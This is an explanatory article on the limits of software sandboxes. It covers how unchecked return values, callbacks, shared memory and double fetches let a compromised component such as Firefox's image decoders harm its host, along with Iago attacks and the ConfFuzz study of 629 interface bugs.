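# Untrusted outputs from sandboxed code: interface bugs, tainted data and result checking

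## What a sandbox guarantees and what it leaves to the host

A sandbox is a confined region where code can run but cannot directly read or write the memory of the surrounding program, called the host. Programmers use sandboxes for code they do not fully trust, such as a plug-in from another company, a device driver, or a library that decodes images or sound. The host calls the sandboxed component and then uses what it returns. Calls, results, shared data and files all cross the boundary between the two, and confining the component's memory does not make them safe to use. An image decoder that cannot touch a browser's memory can still return a false length, a forged address or the wrong picture, and the browser's own code may then cause harm by using it.

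Browsers show why sandboxing is useful. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Firefox needs dozens of third-party libraries to decode fonts, images, audio and video. Almost all of them are written in C, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. One such error, in the audio library libvorbis, was enough for an attack on Firefox at the 2018 Pwn2Own hacking contest.

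### How confinement works

The older way to confine a component is to run it in its own process, so that the processor's memory hardware keeps it out of the host's memory. But calls between processes are slow. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) reported that they take two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary procedure calls, even in a highly optimised system.

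Their alternative, software fault isolation (SFI), leaves the component inside the host's process and rewrites its machine code. The component gets a region of memory whose addresses all share the same upper bits. Before each instruction that might write outside the region, the rewriting tool inserts one instruction that clears the upper bits of the target address and another that sets them to the region's value. If the region runs from 0x10000000 to 0x1000FFFF and the component tries to write to 0x2345ABCD, the inserted instructions change the address to 0x1000ABCD, which is inside the region. The masked address sits in a register that the component's code never modifies, so the write stays inside the region even if an attacker jumps past the first inserted instruction. On the machines of the time, this slowed the component by about 4% on average.

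Masking lets the faulty write still happen, at an address no programmer intended. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that stops the program at the offending instruction, but it needs four extra instructions instead of two. With masking, a bug that might have crashed the component can instead let it keep running and produce garbage. In *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Tan (2017) lists this side effect among the method's open problems.

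Tan also gives the guarantee in exact form. The 1993 design restricted writes and jumps, with reads as a more expensive option; Tan's policy covers all of them:

- Every memory read or write by the component falls within its data region, [DB, DL].
- Every jump lands within its code region, [CB, CL], or on an address in SE, a fixed set of "safe external" addresses outside the sandbox.

The set SE contains the entry points to trusted code. A component with no such entry points and no shared memory is totally isolated, which is rarely desirable.

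WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that browsers and other runtimes translate into machine code, provides much the same guarantee by a different method. A WebAssembly program's pointers are offsets into a block called linear memory, not real machine addresses, and an access beyond the end of the block stops the program. However, this protects only the block as a whole. An overflow can still overwrite a neighbouring object in the same linear memory, according to *Security*, WebAssembly's official account of its security model.

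In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) checked the verifier of Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a recent SFI system for ARM64 processors. They went through all 2^32 possible instruction encodings to find the ones the verifier accepts. For each accepted instruction, an automatic solver then had to prove that no access outside a 4 GiB region can succeed, and that the processor either halts or ends in a state from which the next accepted instruction is also safe. The run took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants and found no bugs in the verifier.

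That is about as firm as assurance gets in this field, and it is an assurance about addresses only. Within its 4 GiB the component can do anything at all, including scrambling its own data. The proof also assumes the correctness of the LFI runtime, the trusted code that handles the component's requests to draw on the screen or send a network packet. Nothing in it concerns the values that the component sends out. (Nor does confinement by itself stop a component from hogging the processor.)

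### The channels that stay open

A component that couldn't send anything out would be useless, so every sandbox has openings. Five are worth keeping in mind.

- Arguments carry data from the host into the sandbox. The risk here is mostly one of leakage. A pointer into the host's memory is no use to the component for reading that memory, but it reveals where the host keeps things, which helps an attacker to aim a forged pointer later.
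- Return values carry numbers, status codes and pointers the other way. The component determines every bit of them.
- Shared memory holds structures that would be slow to copy on every call. The host can reach into the sandbox but the sandbox cannot reach out, so the shared structures normally sit inside the sandbox. If the component has a second thread running, that thread can change them while the host is reading.
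- Callbacks are host functions that sandboxed code may call, for instance to fetch more of an image as it downloads. The component chooses the parameters, and it also chooses the moment.
- Files work like slow return values: the component writes one and the host opens it later. Printed text belongs here as well. Wasmtime's *Security*, the documentation of a widely used WebAssembly runtime, warns that text sent to a terminal can contain control sequences which, on some terminals, write files or execute commands. Wasmtime now replaces these with inert characters.

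In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) name return values, shared memory and callback parameters as the routes by which a sandboxed component can corrupt its host. They call a flaw that allows this a compartment interface vulnerability; the shorter name is interface bug. They define all such flaws as instances of a much older problem, the confused deputy.

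### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It tells a "nearly true story" that involves no memory error and took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The same directory held a file named STAT, where the compiler recorded which language features people used, and a file named BILL, with the company's billing information. So that the compiler could write to STAT, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The compiler also had an ordinary convenience: a user could name a file to receive debugging output. Then this happened:

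1. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license for SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

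The access check in the third step worked as designed. It compared the program making the request with the file, and the compiler did have the right to write in SYSX. But the compiler had two sources of authority, its license for writing the statistics and the user's own rights for writing the user's output. A request to open a file did not indicate which one it relied on. The compiler's license therefore allowed it to overwrite BILL for a user who had no right to do so himself.

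Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and they all fail. Making the compiler refuse file names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing names in SYSX could also have blocked someone with proper access to that directory, and its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have had to update the compiler each time a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program pick one of its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the full conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

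He concluded that the design should not have separated identifying a file from granting permission to write to it. The compiler used a name, which anybody could supply, to identify the file, and a different mechanism decided whether the compiler could write to it. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler holds one for STAT and uses it only for statistics, while the user supplies one for the debugging file. A user with no rights over BILL can't supply a capability for it, so the attack can't start.

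UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a Unix version of this, in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file descriptor, a handle that a process cannot obtain by guessing. WASI, the standard interface through which WebAssembly programs reach files and networks, uses the same principle today. As WASI's *Security* describes, a program has no access to anything until the host grants it.

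Hardy worked for Key Logic, the firm behind the capability-based system KeyKOS, so his remark that such systems usually came out smaller than their rivals deserves the same skepticism as any vendor's claim. His diagnosis holds up without that remark and fits the sandbox closely. WASI limits what the component can reach on its own, but the host keeps full authority over its own memory and usually over the user's files. A pointer, length or file name returned by the component is a name in Hardy's sense and carries no authority, so a host that acts on it unchecked does so with its own authority.

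### Three kinds of harm

What happens next depends on the output and on how the host uses it. The different ways an image decoder can go wrong may help illustrate this.

The decoder can cause the host to corrupt its own memory. Narayan and colleagues give an example from Firefox's JPEG code. The library keeps count of the current row of pixels, and the browser multiplies that count by the row's width to find where the row belongs in its own buffer. If the library reports a row far below the bottom of the picture and the browser fails to check, the browser writes pixels over an unrelated part of its memory. This doesn't breach the sandbox, because the browser does the writing and the decoder never writes outside its own region.

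An output from the sandbox can also lead the host to misuse its authority without corrupting any memory. Suppose an image format lets a picture refer to a colour profile in a separate file, and the decoder returns the name of that file for the host to open. A compromised decoder could return the name of the user's private key file instead. The host would then open it with the user's rights and copy the contents into the sandbox. This is the same problem as with Tymshare's billing file, except that the file is read instead of written. Rewriting the host in a memory-safe language would prevent the stray write in the JPEG example but not this attack. Lefeuvre and colleagues apply the term confused deputy to both cases, which is fair because both exploit the host's authority, but it is useful to distinguish them because they need different defences.

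Output can also be well formed but wrong. An image decoder can return the right number of rows, with every value in range, but show a different picture from the one in the file. Checks on lengths and pointers won't catch this, because the lengths and pointers are valid. Narayan and colleagues regard this as a small matter, since an attacker who controls an image decoder "could at worst change how images display". That is mostly right for pictures on a web page, but a changed image is more serious if a program is reading the amount from a photographed cheque. Wrong output is also more serious in zlib, another library in their paper, which browsers use to decompress web pages and the scripts in them. The output can be a valid script of the attacker's choosing, which the browser will run as part of the site.

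### What the attacker can do

Researchers who study interface bugs assume that the component is compromised but the sandbox's isolation holds. In Lefeuvre and colleagues' model, an attacker can run any code inside the component, but the component can enter the host only at the points the host has exposed. Full compromise is a realistic assumption for decoders. An attacker puts a malformed sound or picture on a web page, the file triggers a memory error in the library, and the attacker's instructions then produce the library's outputs. The sandbox does not prevent this, because the takeover happens entirely inside it.

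Under this assumption, the host's programmers can no longer rely on the library's documentation. A function that should return 0 or 1 may return any integer, and two fields that should always agree may disagree. A component that passed every test may behave differently on one critical input. Ordinary bugs need no separate treatment, because an attacker could deliberately send anything a buggy component could send by accident.

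Two dangers fall outside the model. One is the side channel, which leaks secrets through timing or other traces of shared hardware rather than through output. Narayan and colleagues exclude side channels, along with attacks such as Spectre that exploit the processor's speculative execution, partly because browsers leak information between sites this way even when no library is compromised. The other danger is a flaw in the sandbox mechanism itself. Tan reports that a contest run by Google turned up bugs in the verifier of Native Client, Chrome's earlier SFI system, and Sotoudeh and Yedidia acknowledge that earlier versions of LFI accepted instructions that modified registers in unexpected ways. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) examines the heap sandbox of V8, Google's JavaScript engine.

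Those are failures of confinement, and the remedy is better confinement. A mistake in the trusted code that serves the component's requests is a different kind of failure, even when that code ships in the same package as the sandbox. The trusted code runs with the host's authority on data that the component chose, and even a flawless verifier will not catch the mistake.

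## How returned data and callbacks can compromise the host

Firefox's programmers wrote the browser's JPEG code assuming that libjpeg, the image-decoding library, would behave as documented. Without a sandbox, this assumption adds little risk, since an attacker who controls the library already controls the browser's memory. Once the library is sandboxed, any browser code that still relies on the assumption could let the attacker escape. Narayan and colleagues left many such bugs in Firefox when they first sandboxed its libraries. They discovered many of them only after building RLBox, their C++ framework for catching these bugs, and their paper groups the mistakes into a list of pitfalls.

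The JPEG library libjpeg, for example, decodes a picture one row of pixels at a time, as the file arrives from the network. It shares a structure named `mInfo` with the browser, which holds the picture's dimensions, the current row number and pointers to further structures. The browser also gives the library callbacks for fetching more of the file, skipping bytes the library doesn't need and abandoning a broken image. Like other shared structures, `mInfo` sits inside the sandbox, so a compromised library can overwrite any part of it at any time.

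### Unchecked numbers

For an image 1,000 pixels wide and 800 pixels high, with 4 bytes per pixel, the browser allocates a buffer of 3,200,000 bytes, or 4,000 per row. Rows are numbered from 0, and the browser finds where each one starts by multiplying its number by 4,000, so the last row, number 799, starts at byte 3,196,000. If the library reports row 900 instead, the browser writes a row of pixels at byte 3,600,000, which is 400,000 bytes past the end of the buffer. Because the attacker also chose the pixels, they control the data that overwrites whatever object the browser kept there.

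Firefox's loop compared the row number with the picture's height before each write, but the height is another field of `mInfo`, so an attacker who can set the row to 900 can also set the height to 1,000. The width, which is also used in the multiplication, comes from `mInfo` too. A check is useful only if it compares the library's number with one the browser keeps in its own memory.

A copy can also start at the right position but have the wrong length. In the slides for their conference talk, Narayan and colleagues show the browser using the picture's width and the number of colour components per pixel to compute how many bytes to copy. The browser reads both values from the shared structure, so an inflated width makes the copy run past the end of the output buffer.

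The callback for skipping input has a subtler flaw. It receives the number of bytes to skip as a signed integer. In the paper's listing, the callback checks whether this number exceeds the bytes remaining in the input buffer and, if not, adds it to the current reading position. A request to skip -5,000 bytes passes the check because -5,000 is smaller than any amount remaining, and the position moves to before the start of the buffer. A programmer who trusts the library would see no need to check for negative numbers, since a library working as intended would not need to pass one.

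Values returned from a sandbox can each be plausible but impossible in combination. *The V8 Sandbox*, the V8 team's account of its heap sandbox, gives the example of a function outside the sandbox that collects the names of an object's properties. The function reads the total number of properties and makes a list of that length. It then reads how many properties sit directly inside the object and copies that many names into the list. In an uncorrupted object, the second number never exceeds the first. But an attacker who can write to the heap can set the total to 5 and the second number to 50, which makes the function write 45 entries past the end of the list.

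C marks the end of a string with a zero byte. If the component returns a string without one, the host keeps reading into whatever memory follows. Lefeuvre and colleagues classify this as a use of "corrupted objects", which they consider hard to prevent in general because an object's validity depends entirely on what it means in the interface and to its users.

### Pointers in both directions

A false row number can only move a write away from a particular buffer. A false pointer can aim anywhere in the host's memory.

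In the JPEG decoder, the callback that fetches more input receives a pointer called `jd`, which should point to the shared structure. The browser follows it to find a second pointer, `src`, and then stores the address of the new data at a fixed offset from where `src` points. If the browser doesn't check `jd`, an attacker can make it read from any address. If it doesn't check `src`, the attacker can make it write to any address, even if it has checked `jd`, because a genuine `jd` points to sandbox memory, where the attacker can change `src`. Security researchers use the term "gadget" for legitimate code that an attacker can steer in this way.

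This gadget lets the attacker choose where to write, but the value written is always the address of some image data. The attacker supplied that data, so they can still use the gadget to make one of the browser's own pointers point to it.

Lefeuvre and colleagues found a callback with no such restriction in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program. Cali, a tool that automatically splits existing programs into compartments, had moved ImageMagick's PostScript library, libghostscript, into a separate process. The library could still call an ImageMagick callback meant for passing on messages. This callback takes a destination, a source and a length from the library and copies that many bytes from the source to the destination. A compromised library can therefore write to ImageMagick's memory any number of times, so running it in a separate process gives no protection.

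Pointers also cause trouble when the sandbox and the host represent them differently. WebAssembly uses 32-bit offsets, while Firefox uses 64-bit addresses. Converting one to the other is called pointer swizzling. If the sandbox's memory begins at 0x7F1200000000, the offset 0x00012340 corresponds to the host address 0x7F1200012340. If a programmer forgets the conversion, the browser treats 0x00012340 as a full address. At best, the browser crashes immediately and someone finds the mistake. Otherwise, it reads or writes at a low address that the attacker picked.

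Swizzles are easy to miss because pointers can sit several levels down in nested structures. Narayan and colleagues give the example of `mInfo.err`, a pointer to an error record. When the browser runs out of memory, it stores an error code through this pointer. If the developer hasn't converted the pointer, that store becomes a write gadget. The addresses it can reach depend on how the pointer is represented. A bare 32-bit offset covers only the lowest 4 GiB of the address space. But if the browser also reads the structure using its own 64-bit layout, it takes the four bytes after the offset as the upper half of the address, and the attacker controls those as well.

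An attacker with a write gadget still needs to know which address to overwrite. Operating systems make this difficult with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts. The host can accidentally defeat ASLR by passing one of its own pointers into the sandbox. Firefox did this during normal decoder setup, when it stored the address of its decoder object in a field of `mInfo` so that callbacks could find it later. The first field of that object points to a table of function addresses, so an attacker who knows the object's address knows where to look for the browser's code. Combined with an arbitrary write, this can be enough to run any code in the browser, according to Narayan and colleagues.

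Leaks of this sort can happen without a programmer deliberately passing a pointer. Compilers leave unused gaps between the fields of a structure, and Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that these gaps and any unfilled fields can carry old data across the boundary. That data could include an address left over from an earlier use of the same memory, which would be enough to cause the leak.

### Values that change after the check

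Suppose the browser does compare the row number with its own record of the height. In simplified form, the code for the 1,000 by 800 image is:

```
if (info->row < 800)
    dest = pixels + info->row * 4000;
```

The check is correct, and 800 is a number the attacker can't alter. But the code reads `info->row` twice, and `info` is in the sandbox's memory. If the compromised library has a second thread running, the following can happen:

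1. The library's second thread sets the row number to 799.
2. The browser reads 799, compares it with 800 and goes on.
3. The second thread changes the row number to 900.
4. The browser reads the row number again, gets 900, and computes an offset of 3,600,000.

The browser writes 400,000 bytes past the end of its buffer, as it would have with no check. This bug is called a double fetch, and the browser can prevent it here by copying the row number into its own memory first, then checking and using the copy. In real code the two reads are often in different functions, and Narayan and colleagues found many cases in Firefox where several reads and writes of the same field were scattered through the code. This can happen without a second thread if the browser calls the library between the check and the use, since the library can change the number during that call.

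The attacker has to change the value between two reads that may be only a few instructions apart, but can try many times. An image with 800 rows offers up to 800 chances, and a web page can contain many images. The attacker can also time the change instead of guessing. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (Schwarz, Gruss and colleagues, 2017) describes such an attack on operating system kernels, which have the same problem when they read memory belonging to an ordinary program. The attacking program removes the shared value from the processor's cache and then repeatedly times how long it takes to read. A fast read means that the value is back in the cache, so the kernel has just fetched it, and the program changes the value at that moment. This raised the success rate to up to 97%. The attacking program ran as native code, and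 a sandbox that withholds the necessary instructions or precise timers would make the method harder to use.

The name "double fetch" dates from 2008, when Fermin Serna of Microsoft used it for a flaw in Windows, according to *Double Fetch Vulnerabilities in C and C++* (Dunn, 2022). The Windows kernel read a length from a program's memory to decide how large a buffer to allocate, then read it again to decide how many bytes to copy. A program that changed the length from 100 to 10,000 between the two reads would overflow the buffer. Dunn also describes an earlier case of the same mistake, a 2005 Linux flaw in which one loop checked the lengths of a series of messages and a second loop fetched the lengths again as it copied the messages.

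Reading a value twice is often harmless, for instance when the code checks it again after the second read. Schwarz and colleagues therefore use "double-fetch bug" only for cases that an attacker can exploit. They cite an earlier search of the Linux kernel that found 90 double fetches, only 3 of which were identified as exploitable after days of manual analysis.

A compiler can turn one read into two, so reading the source code may not reveal the problem. Dunn describes a case in Xen, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. The C code chose between several actions according to a number in shared memory, which it appeared to read once. The GCC compiler produced one read to check that the number was within the permitted range and a second to look up the next instruction address in a table. An attacker who changed the number from 3 to 3,000 between these reads would make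 the program take its next address from far outside the table.

The C standard permits GCC's translation because it lets a compiler assume that nothing else is changing a variable, unless the programmer declares it `volatile`. Dunn concludes that the source code is at fault whenever it permits such a translation, even if a given compiler does not make it. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* also lists double fetches among the flaws found in the trusted code around V8's heap sandbox.

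### Callbacks at the wrong moment

A compromised library controls the timing, parameters and thread of its callbacks. Narayan and colleagues describe three attacks that use this control against the JPEG decoder.

One attack uses a field in `mInfo` where Firefox leaves the address of its decoder object, which is outside the sandbox. When libjpeg asks for more input, the callback reads the address from this field and uses the object. The field leaks the address to the sandboxed code, and an attacker can also replace it with a false one. The attacker builds a counterfeit object inside the sandbox, with a counterfeit table of functions, and puts its address in the field. When the browser next calls one of the object's functions, it looks up the function in the counterfeit table and jumps to an address the attacker chose. Checking that the pointer stays inside the sandbox would have stopped the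 stray reads and writes described earlier, but it doesn't stop this attack because the counterfeit object is inside the sandbox.

A compromised library can also attack the host without returning false data, by invoking a callback at the wrong time. Firefox handles broken JPEG images with the C functions `setjmp` and `longjmp`. `setjmp` saves the processor's state, including the place in the code to return to. `longjmp` restores that state, which returns the program to the saved place no matter how deep in nested calls it was. libjpeg reports an error by invoking a callback that calls `longjmp`. If a compromised libjpeg invokes the callback before the browser has called `setjmp`, the browser loads its processor state from memory that hasn't been properly initialized and continues from whatever address that memory contains. An attacker who can influence the memory's contents can take over the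 browser. The problem would be worse in a straightforward port, because the saved state would be in sandbox memory.

The same thing can happen wherever the host expects calls in a certain order but doesn't enforce it. Lefeuvre and colleagues give the general case of a component that has access to two functions, `init` and `work`, and calls `work` first. Even if each function is correct on its own, this can lead to the use of pointers that haven't been set yet or memory that the host has already freed.

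In the third attack, Firefox decodes two images in parallel, each with its own thread and decoder object. A compromised library can pass the first image's decoder object to the callbacks on both threads. If the first thread then needs a larger input buffer, enlarging it can move the data and free the old memory. The second thread may still be reading the old memory, which the browser may already have reused for something else. This bug, a use-after-free, is a common starting point for attacks. The library's pointer is valid and leads to a real decoder object, so to catch the attack, a validator would have to know that the object belongs to the other thread.

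Threads usually rely on locks to avoid interfering with each other. If a lock is stored in shared memory, the sandboxed component can mark it as free while a host thread holds it, letting a second thread access the protected data at the same time. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat this as a separate class of interface bug and report that no existing framework solves it.

### Iago attacks

These problems can also arise when the untrusted code isn't a library, or when it has more privileges than the host. In the years before RLBox, several research groups tried to run trusted applications on an operating system that might be malicious. One system, Overshadow, encrypted an application's memory whenever the kernel was in control and detected any changes the kernel had made. The kernel still had to handle system calls, the requests a program makes to open files or obtain memory. Here the application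 was the host, and the kernel was the untrusted component whose results it used.

In *Iago Attacks*, Checkoway and Shacham (2013) asked what a malicious kernel in this position could do just by choosing its return values. They named the attacks after the character in *Othello* who ruins the hero through what he tells him.

Their simplest example is a program that requests 1,024 bytes of new memory and then reads a file into it. The kernel chooses the address of the new memory, and a malicious kernel can return one on the program's stack, which holds, among other things, the addresses to which the program's functions will return. The program then copies the file over its own stack. If the file contains suitable return addresses, the program will run fragments of its own code in an order the attacker chose. Many programs that never request memory this way themselves are also vulnerable, because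 the standard C functions for reading files do it for them.

They then attacked a program whose only statement was a call to `malloc(100)`, the C function that supplies 100 bytes of memory. It obtains memory from the kernel by asking it to extend the program's data area, and the kernel replies with the address where the area now ends. From the first few replies, `malloc` works out where its pool of memory starts, S, and where it ends, E. It sets aside a piece of *n* bytes for the caller and records the size of what is left:

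- The record goes at address S + *n* + 4.
- Its value is E − S − *n*, plus 1 as a marker.

The address and the number written there both depend on S and E, so a kernel can choose replies that make `malloc` write any number to any address, subject to some alignment rules. In the worked example, *n* is 104: the 100 bytes requested plus 4 for bookkeeping. With S at 0xBFFFDFD0, `malloc` writes to 0xBFFFE03C, where the program had saved a return address. With E at 0x77EF0048, and arithmetic that wraps around at 32 bits, the number written is 0xB7EF2011. This is the address one byte into `gets`, a standard function that reads a line of input and still works when its first byte is skipped.

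So when `malloc` finished, the program continued in `gets`, which requested a buffer. The kernel returned an address on the stack, and the input overwrote the stack as in the earlier example. The program should have exited silently but printed "Hi there!" instead. A longer input could have made it compute anything.

A similar attack made a test server from the OpenSSL encryption library print its private key. The kernel limited the server's memory so that a later request for a buffer to hold decrypted messages had to go through the vulnerable route. The attacker then connected to the server and sent the malicious input over the encrypted connection, and the server decrypted it directly onto its own stack.

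These experiments used a modified Linux kernel, with address randomisation turned off for convenience. Turning it off matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a malicious kernel decides where a program's memory goes. Checkoway and Shacham showed that shielding the application's memory isn't sufficient by itself. They did not attack Overshadow, and they say that a particular protection system might have special handling that blocks their attacks.

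Some of the attacks are easy to detect once known. *TrustShadow* (2017) describes a system for ARM processors that compares every newly returned memory address with the application's existing memory and stops the application if they overlap. Checkoway and Shacham had already warned that programs sometimes have good reasons to place new memory over old, and they expected that variants of their attack could work without any overlap.

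Another of their attacks doesn't corrupt memory. The Apache web server starts several child processes to handle encrypted connections, and each inherits the same supply of random data from the parent. To avoid producing identical "random" numbers, every child mixes in the current time and its own process ID, which the kernel assigns. A malicious kernel can record a customer's encrypted session with one child, such as a payment, and then give another child the same process ID and the same time. The second child then generates the same random number as the first, but the server's only protection against a repeated session was that this number would be different. When the kernel replays the recorded messages, the server accepts them, and the customer pays twice unless something else in the payment software catches the repeat.

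It is hard to say what the application should have checked. A process ID is a small number, and the kernel may legitimately reuse one after its process has ended. Apache relied on process IDs never repeating within a given second, but nothing guaranteed this.

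## How common interface bugs are and which interfaces avoid them

Researchers came across the bugs in Firefox's JPEG code while sandboxing the browser. To learn whether other programs had similar bugs, Lefeuvre and colleagues built a tool called ConfFuzz and ran it on 25 popular applications, including the Apache and Nginx web servers, ImageMagick and the encryption program GPG. They found 629 distinct interface bugs, with at least one in 36 of the 39 combinations of program and component they tested.

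### How ConfFuzz looks for bugs

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program malformed data and watches for crashes. Most fuzzers supply the data from outside, as a damaged file or network message. ConfFuzz instead alters data inside the program, at a place where a developer might put a sandbox boundary. The program has no actual sandbox, so ConfFuzz simulates one by treating the code on one side of the boundary as compromised and the code on the other side as the victim.

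1. ConfFuzz reads the debugging information that a compiler can attach to a program. This gives it a list of the functions at the interface, with the type of every argument and return value. It finds callbacks while the program runs, by looking for function addresses among the arguments.
2. The researchers give the program a job that uses the interface, such as converting an image.
3. At each call or return, ConfFuzz may change something that a compromised component could change. It might point a pointer at unmapped memory, replace a number with the largest possible integer, or overwrite bytes in a shared structure.
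4. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for detecting memory errors, reports any illegal access. ConfFuzz ignores crashes in the code that plays the attacker, since a compromised component gains nothing by crashing itself.
5. If the crash is new, ConfFuzz repeats the run with fewer changes until it has the smallest set that still causes the crash.

ConfFuzz then adds a little to the altered value and tries again. If the faulty address changes to match, an attacker can control which address is accessed, and ConfFuzz records the bug as "arbitrary".

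ConfFuzz starts by altering data at every opportunity. Crashes on early calls prevent the program from reaching later ones, so once new crashes become rare, ConfFuzz leaves most of the early calls alone.

The 39 scenarios involve 36 different interfaces, because some components appear in more than one application. Sixteen of the scenarios came from papers on 12 existing isolation frameworks, only two of which protected against any class of interface bug.

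In 31 scenarios, the program calls an untrusted component, such as Firefox's image decoder. In the other eight, a trusted component, such as an encryption library that holds secret keys, needs protection from the larger program that calls it. Lefeuvre and colleagues call this arrangement a safebox. In a safebox, the attacker controls the arguments to the component's functions instead of the return values.

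### What the bugs allow

ConfFuzz recorded 15,371 crashes, which came down to 629 bugs after it removed duplicates. The numbers in brackets are the arbitrary ones.

| | Untrusted component (31 scenarios) | Untrusted caller (8 scenarios) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct bugs | 379 | 250 | 629 |
| Illegal read | 246 (192) | 154 (97) | 400 (289) |
| Illegal write | 124 (105) | 60 (17) | 184 (122) |
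| Illegal execution | 12 (5) | 3 (2) | 15 (7) |
| Misuse of the memory allocator | 24 | 78 | 102 |
| Use of a null pointer | 195 | 103 | 298 |

The effects add up to 999 because 224 of the bugs have more than one effect. About 72% of the read bugs, 66% of the write bugs and 47% of the execution bugs were arbitrary. Among write bugs, 85% were arbitrary when the component was untrusted, compared with 28% when the caller was untrusted. But all eight safebox scenarios had at least one arbitrary read, which is the access an attacker needs to steal a key.

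The bugs in the null-pointer row are less serious. A null pointer has the value zero, and a program that follows one normally just crashes. This often happened when ConfFuzz changed a component's return value to report success and the program then used data that had never been filled in. A sandboxed decoder that triggers such a crash disrupts the browser but doesn't take control of it.

### The eight classes

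Lefeuvre and colleagues sort interface bugs into eight classes. ConfFuzz did not look for all of them.

| Class | What goes wrong | Did ConfFuzz test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed addresses | The host reveals where its code or data sits in memory | No |
| Exposed confidential data | The host reveals secrets, such as keys or user data | No |
| Corrupted pointer | The host follows a false address | Yes |
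| Corrupted index | The host uses a false size, offset or position | Yes |
| Corrupted object | The host uses a malformed string, number, file handle or structure | Yes |
| Assumed call order | The host expects calls in a certain order but doesn't enforce it | Partly; it found none |
| Corrupted lock | The host relies on a lock that the component has altered | Partly |
| Change after the check | The component changes shared data between the host's check and its use (a double fetch) | No |

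Confidential data usually leaks because the host shares more than the component needs, or through the same unfilled fields and gaps that can expose addresses. For example, if a shared structure reuses memory that held a password, it may still contain part of the password. Some tools check that data marked as sensitive never crosses the boundary, but developers have to mark the right data. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, past attempts to isolate OpenSSL's secrets failed because developers misidentified which data was private.

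Nginx had a corrupted-lock bug for about a decade. Its worker processes handle network traffic under a more privileged master process, and they share locks in memory. When a worker crashes while holding a lock, the master releases the lock so the other workers don't wait forever. A compromised worker can put a false pointer inside the lock and then crash on purpose, which makes the master follow the pointer. The harm is small because the master overwrites memory only where the existing bytes match the worker's process ID. The bug is still instructive because Nginx's developers designed this separation themselves and the program was already widely used.

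No framework that Lefeuvre and colleagues reviewed deals with all eight classes, and this includes RLBox, which they consider the most comprehensive.

### What makes an interface vulnerable

Lefeuvre and colleagues found no correlation between the number of functions in an interface and the number of bugs (|r| below 0.1), though 39 data points are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A direct comparison of libpng and libtiff, which ImageMagick uses for similar work, is more persuasive. The researchers had ImageMagick do the same image-conversion job with each library. The job called 17 functions in libpng and 13 in libtiff, but libpng's interface had 44 bugs and libtiff's had 14.

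The data that crosses the interface mattered more. Integers and custom structures were involved in 85% of the bugs, and text strings and raw buffers in 33%. A few objects often accounted for most of an interface's bugs.

Apache shows how much one object can affect the number of interface bugs. The server has a module, or add-on, that uses a library called libmarkdown to convert Markdown text into web pages. A developer worried about the conversion code could put the boundary around the whole module or only around the library. ConfFuzz found 71 bugs at the module's interface, which has one function, and 13 at the library's, which has four.

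The reason is that Apache passes every module a structure describing the current request. This structure has more than 75 fields, over 60% of them pointers, and many lead to further structures such as memory pools, server settings and locks. A typical module needs only a few of these. The library, by contrast, has no access to Apache's internals. Modules for Nginx, Redis and lighttpd had the same problem. The five module scenarios produced 132 of the 246 read bugs found with an untrusted component. These modules were fast and flexible because the server exposed its internal state to them, which makes such programs harder to divide into sandboxes than developers often assume.

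Some bugs appear in code that never deals with the untrusted component directly. The download tool curl uses one library, libnghttp2, to handle the HTTP/2 web protocol and another, libssl, for encryption. To send data, libnghttp2 invokes a curl callback with a pointer and a length, and curl forwards both to libssl. If a compromised libnghttp2 supplies a false pointer, libssl crashes. In about a third of the scenarios, ConfFuzz crashed more than one component in this way or a similar one. It isn't obvious where the check belongs, because curl receives the data first but may lack the information needed to validate it, while libssl receives the data from curl, which it treats as trusted.

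About 42% of the crashes needed more than one alteration. In many of these, ConfFuzz first made a function return an error and then exploited a bug in the error-handling code. With Nginx's GeoIP module, which looks up visitors' locations, ConfFuzz corrupted a shared configuration object. If the module reported success, Nginx crashed almost at once. If it reported failure, Nginx skipped the step that crashed, returned to an earlier function and used the corrupted object there, which exposed further bugs. A host that looks at the error code before checking the rest of the data therefore lets the attacker choose which code will use that data.

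Memory allocation was another common source of bugs. Some programs let a component call the program's own memory allocator, for speed or to keep statistics. A compromised component can then free memory that the program is still using. ConfFuzz found 102 bugs that corrupted an allocator, of which 77 came from GPG and its encryption library, libgcrypt.

In the three scenarios without bugs, data flows through the interface in only one direction. The BIND 9 name server uses libxml2 to write statistics to a file, and the Unix command `su` sends log messages to a library called libaudit. Neither program uses anything the library sends back. The third scenario was a test program that called all 47 functions of libxml2's writing interface. Lefeuvre and colleagues also inspected these interfaces by hand and concluded that interface bugs were impossible in them. The web proxy Squid, which uses a different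 part of libxml2, had 12 interface bugs.

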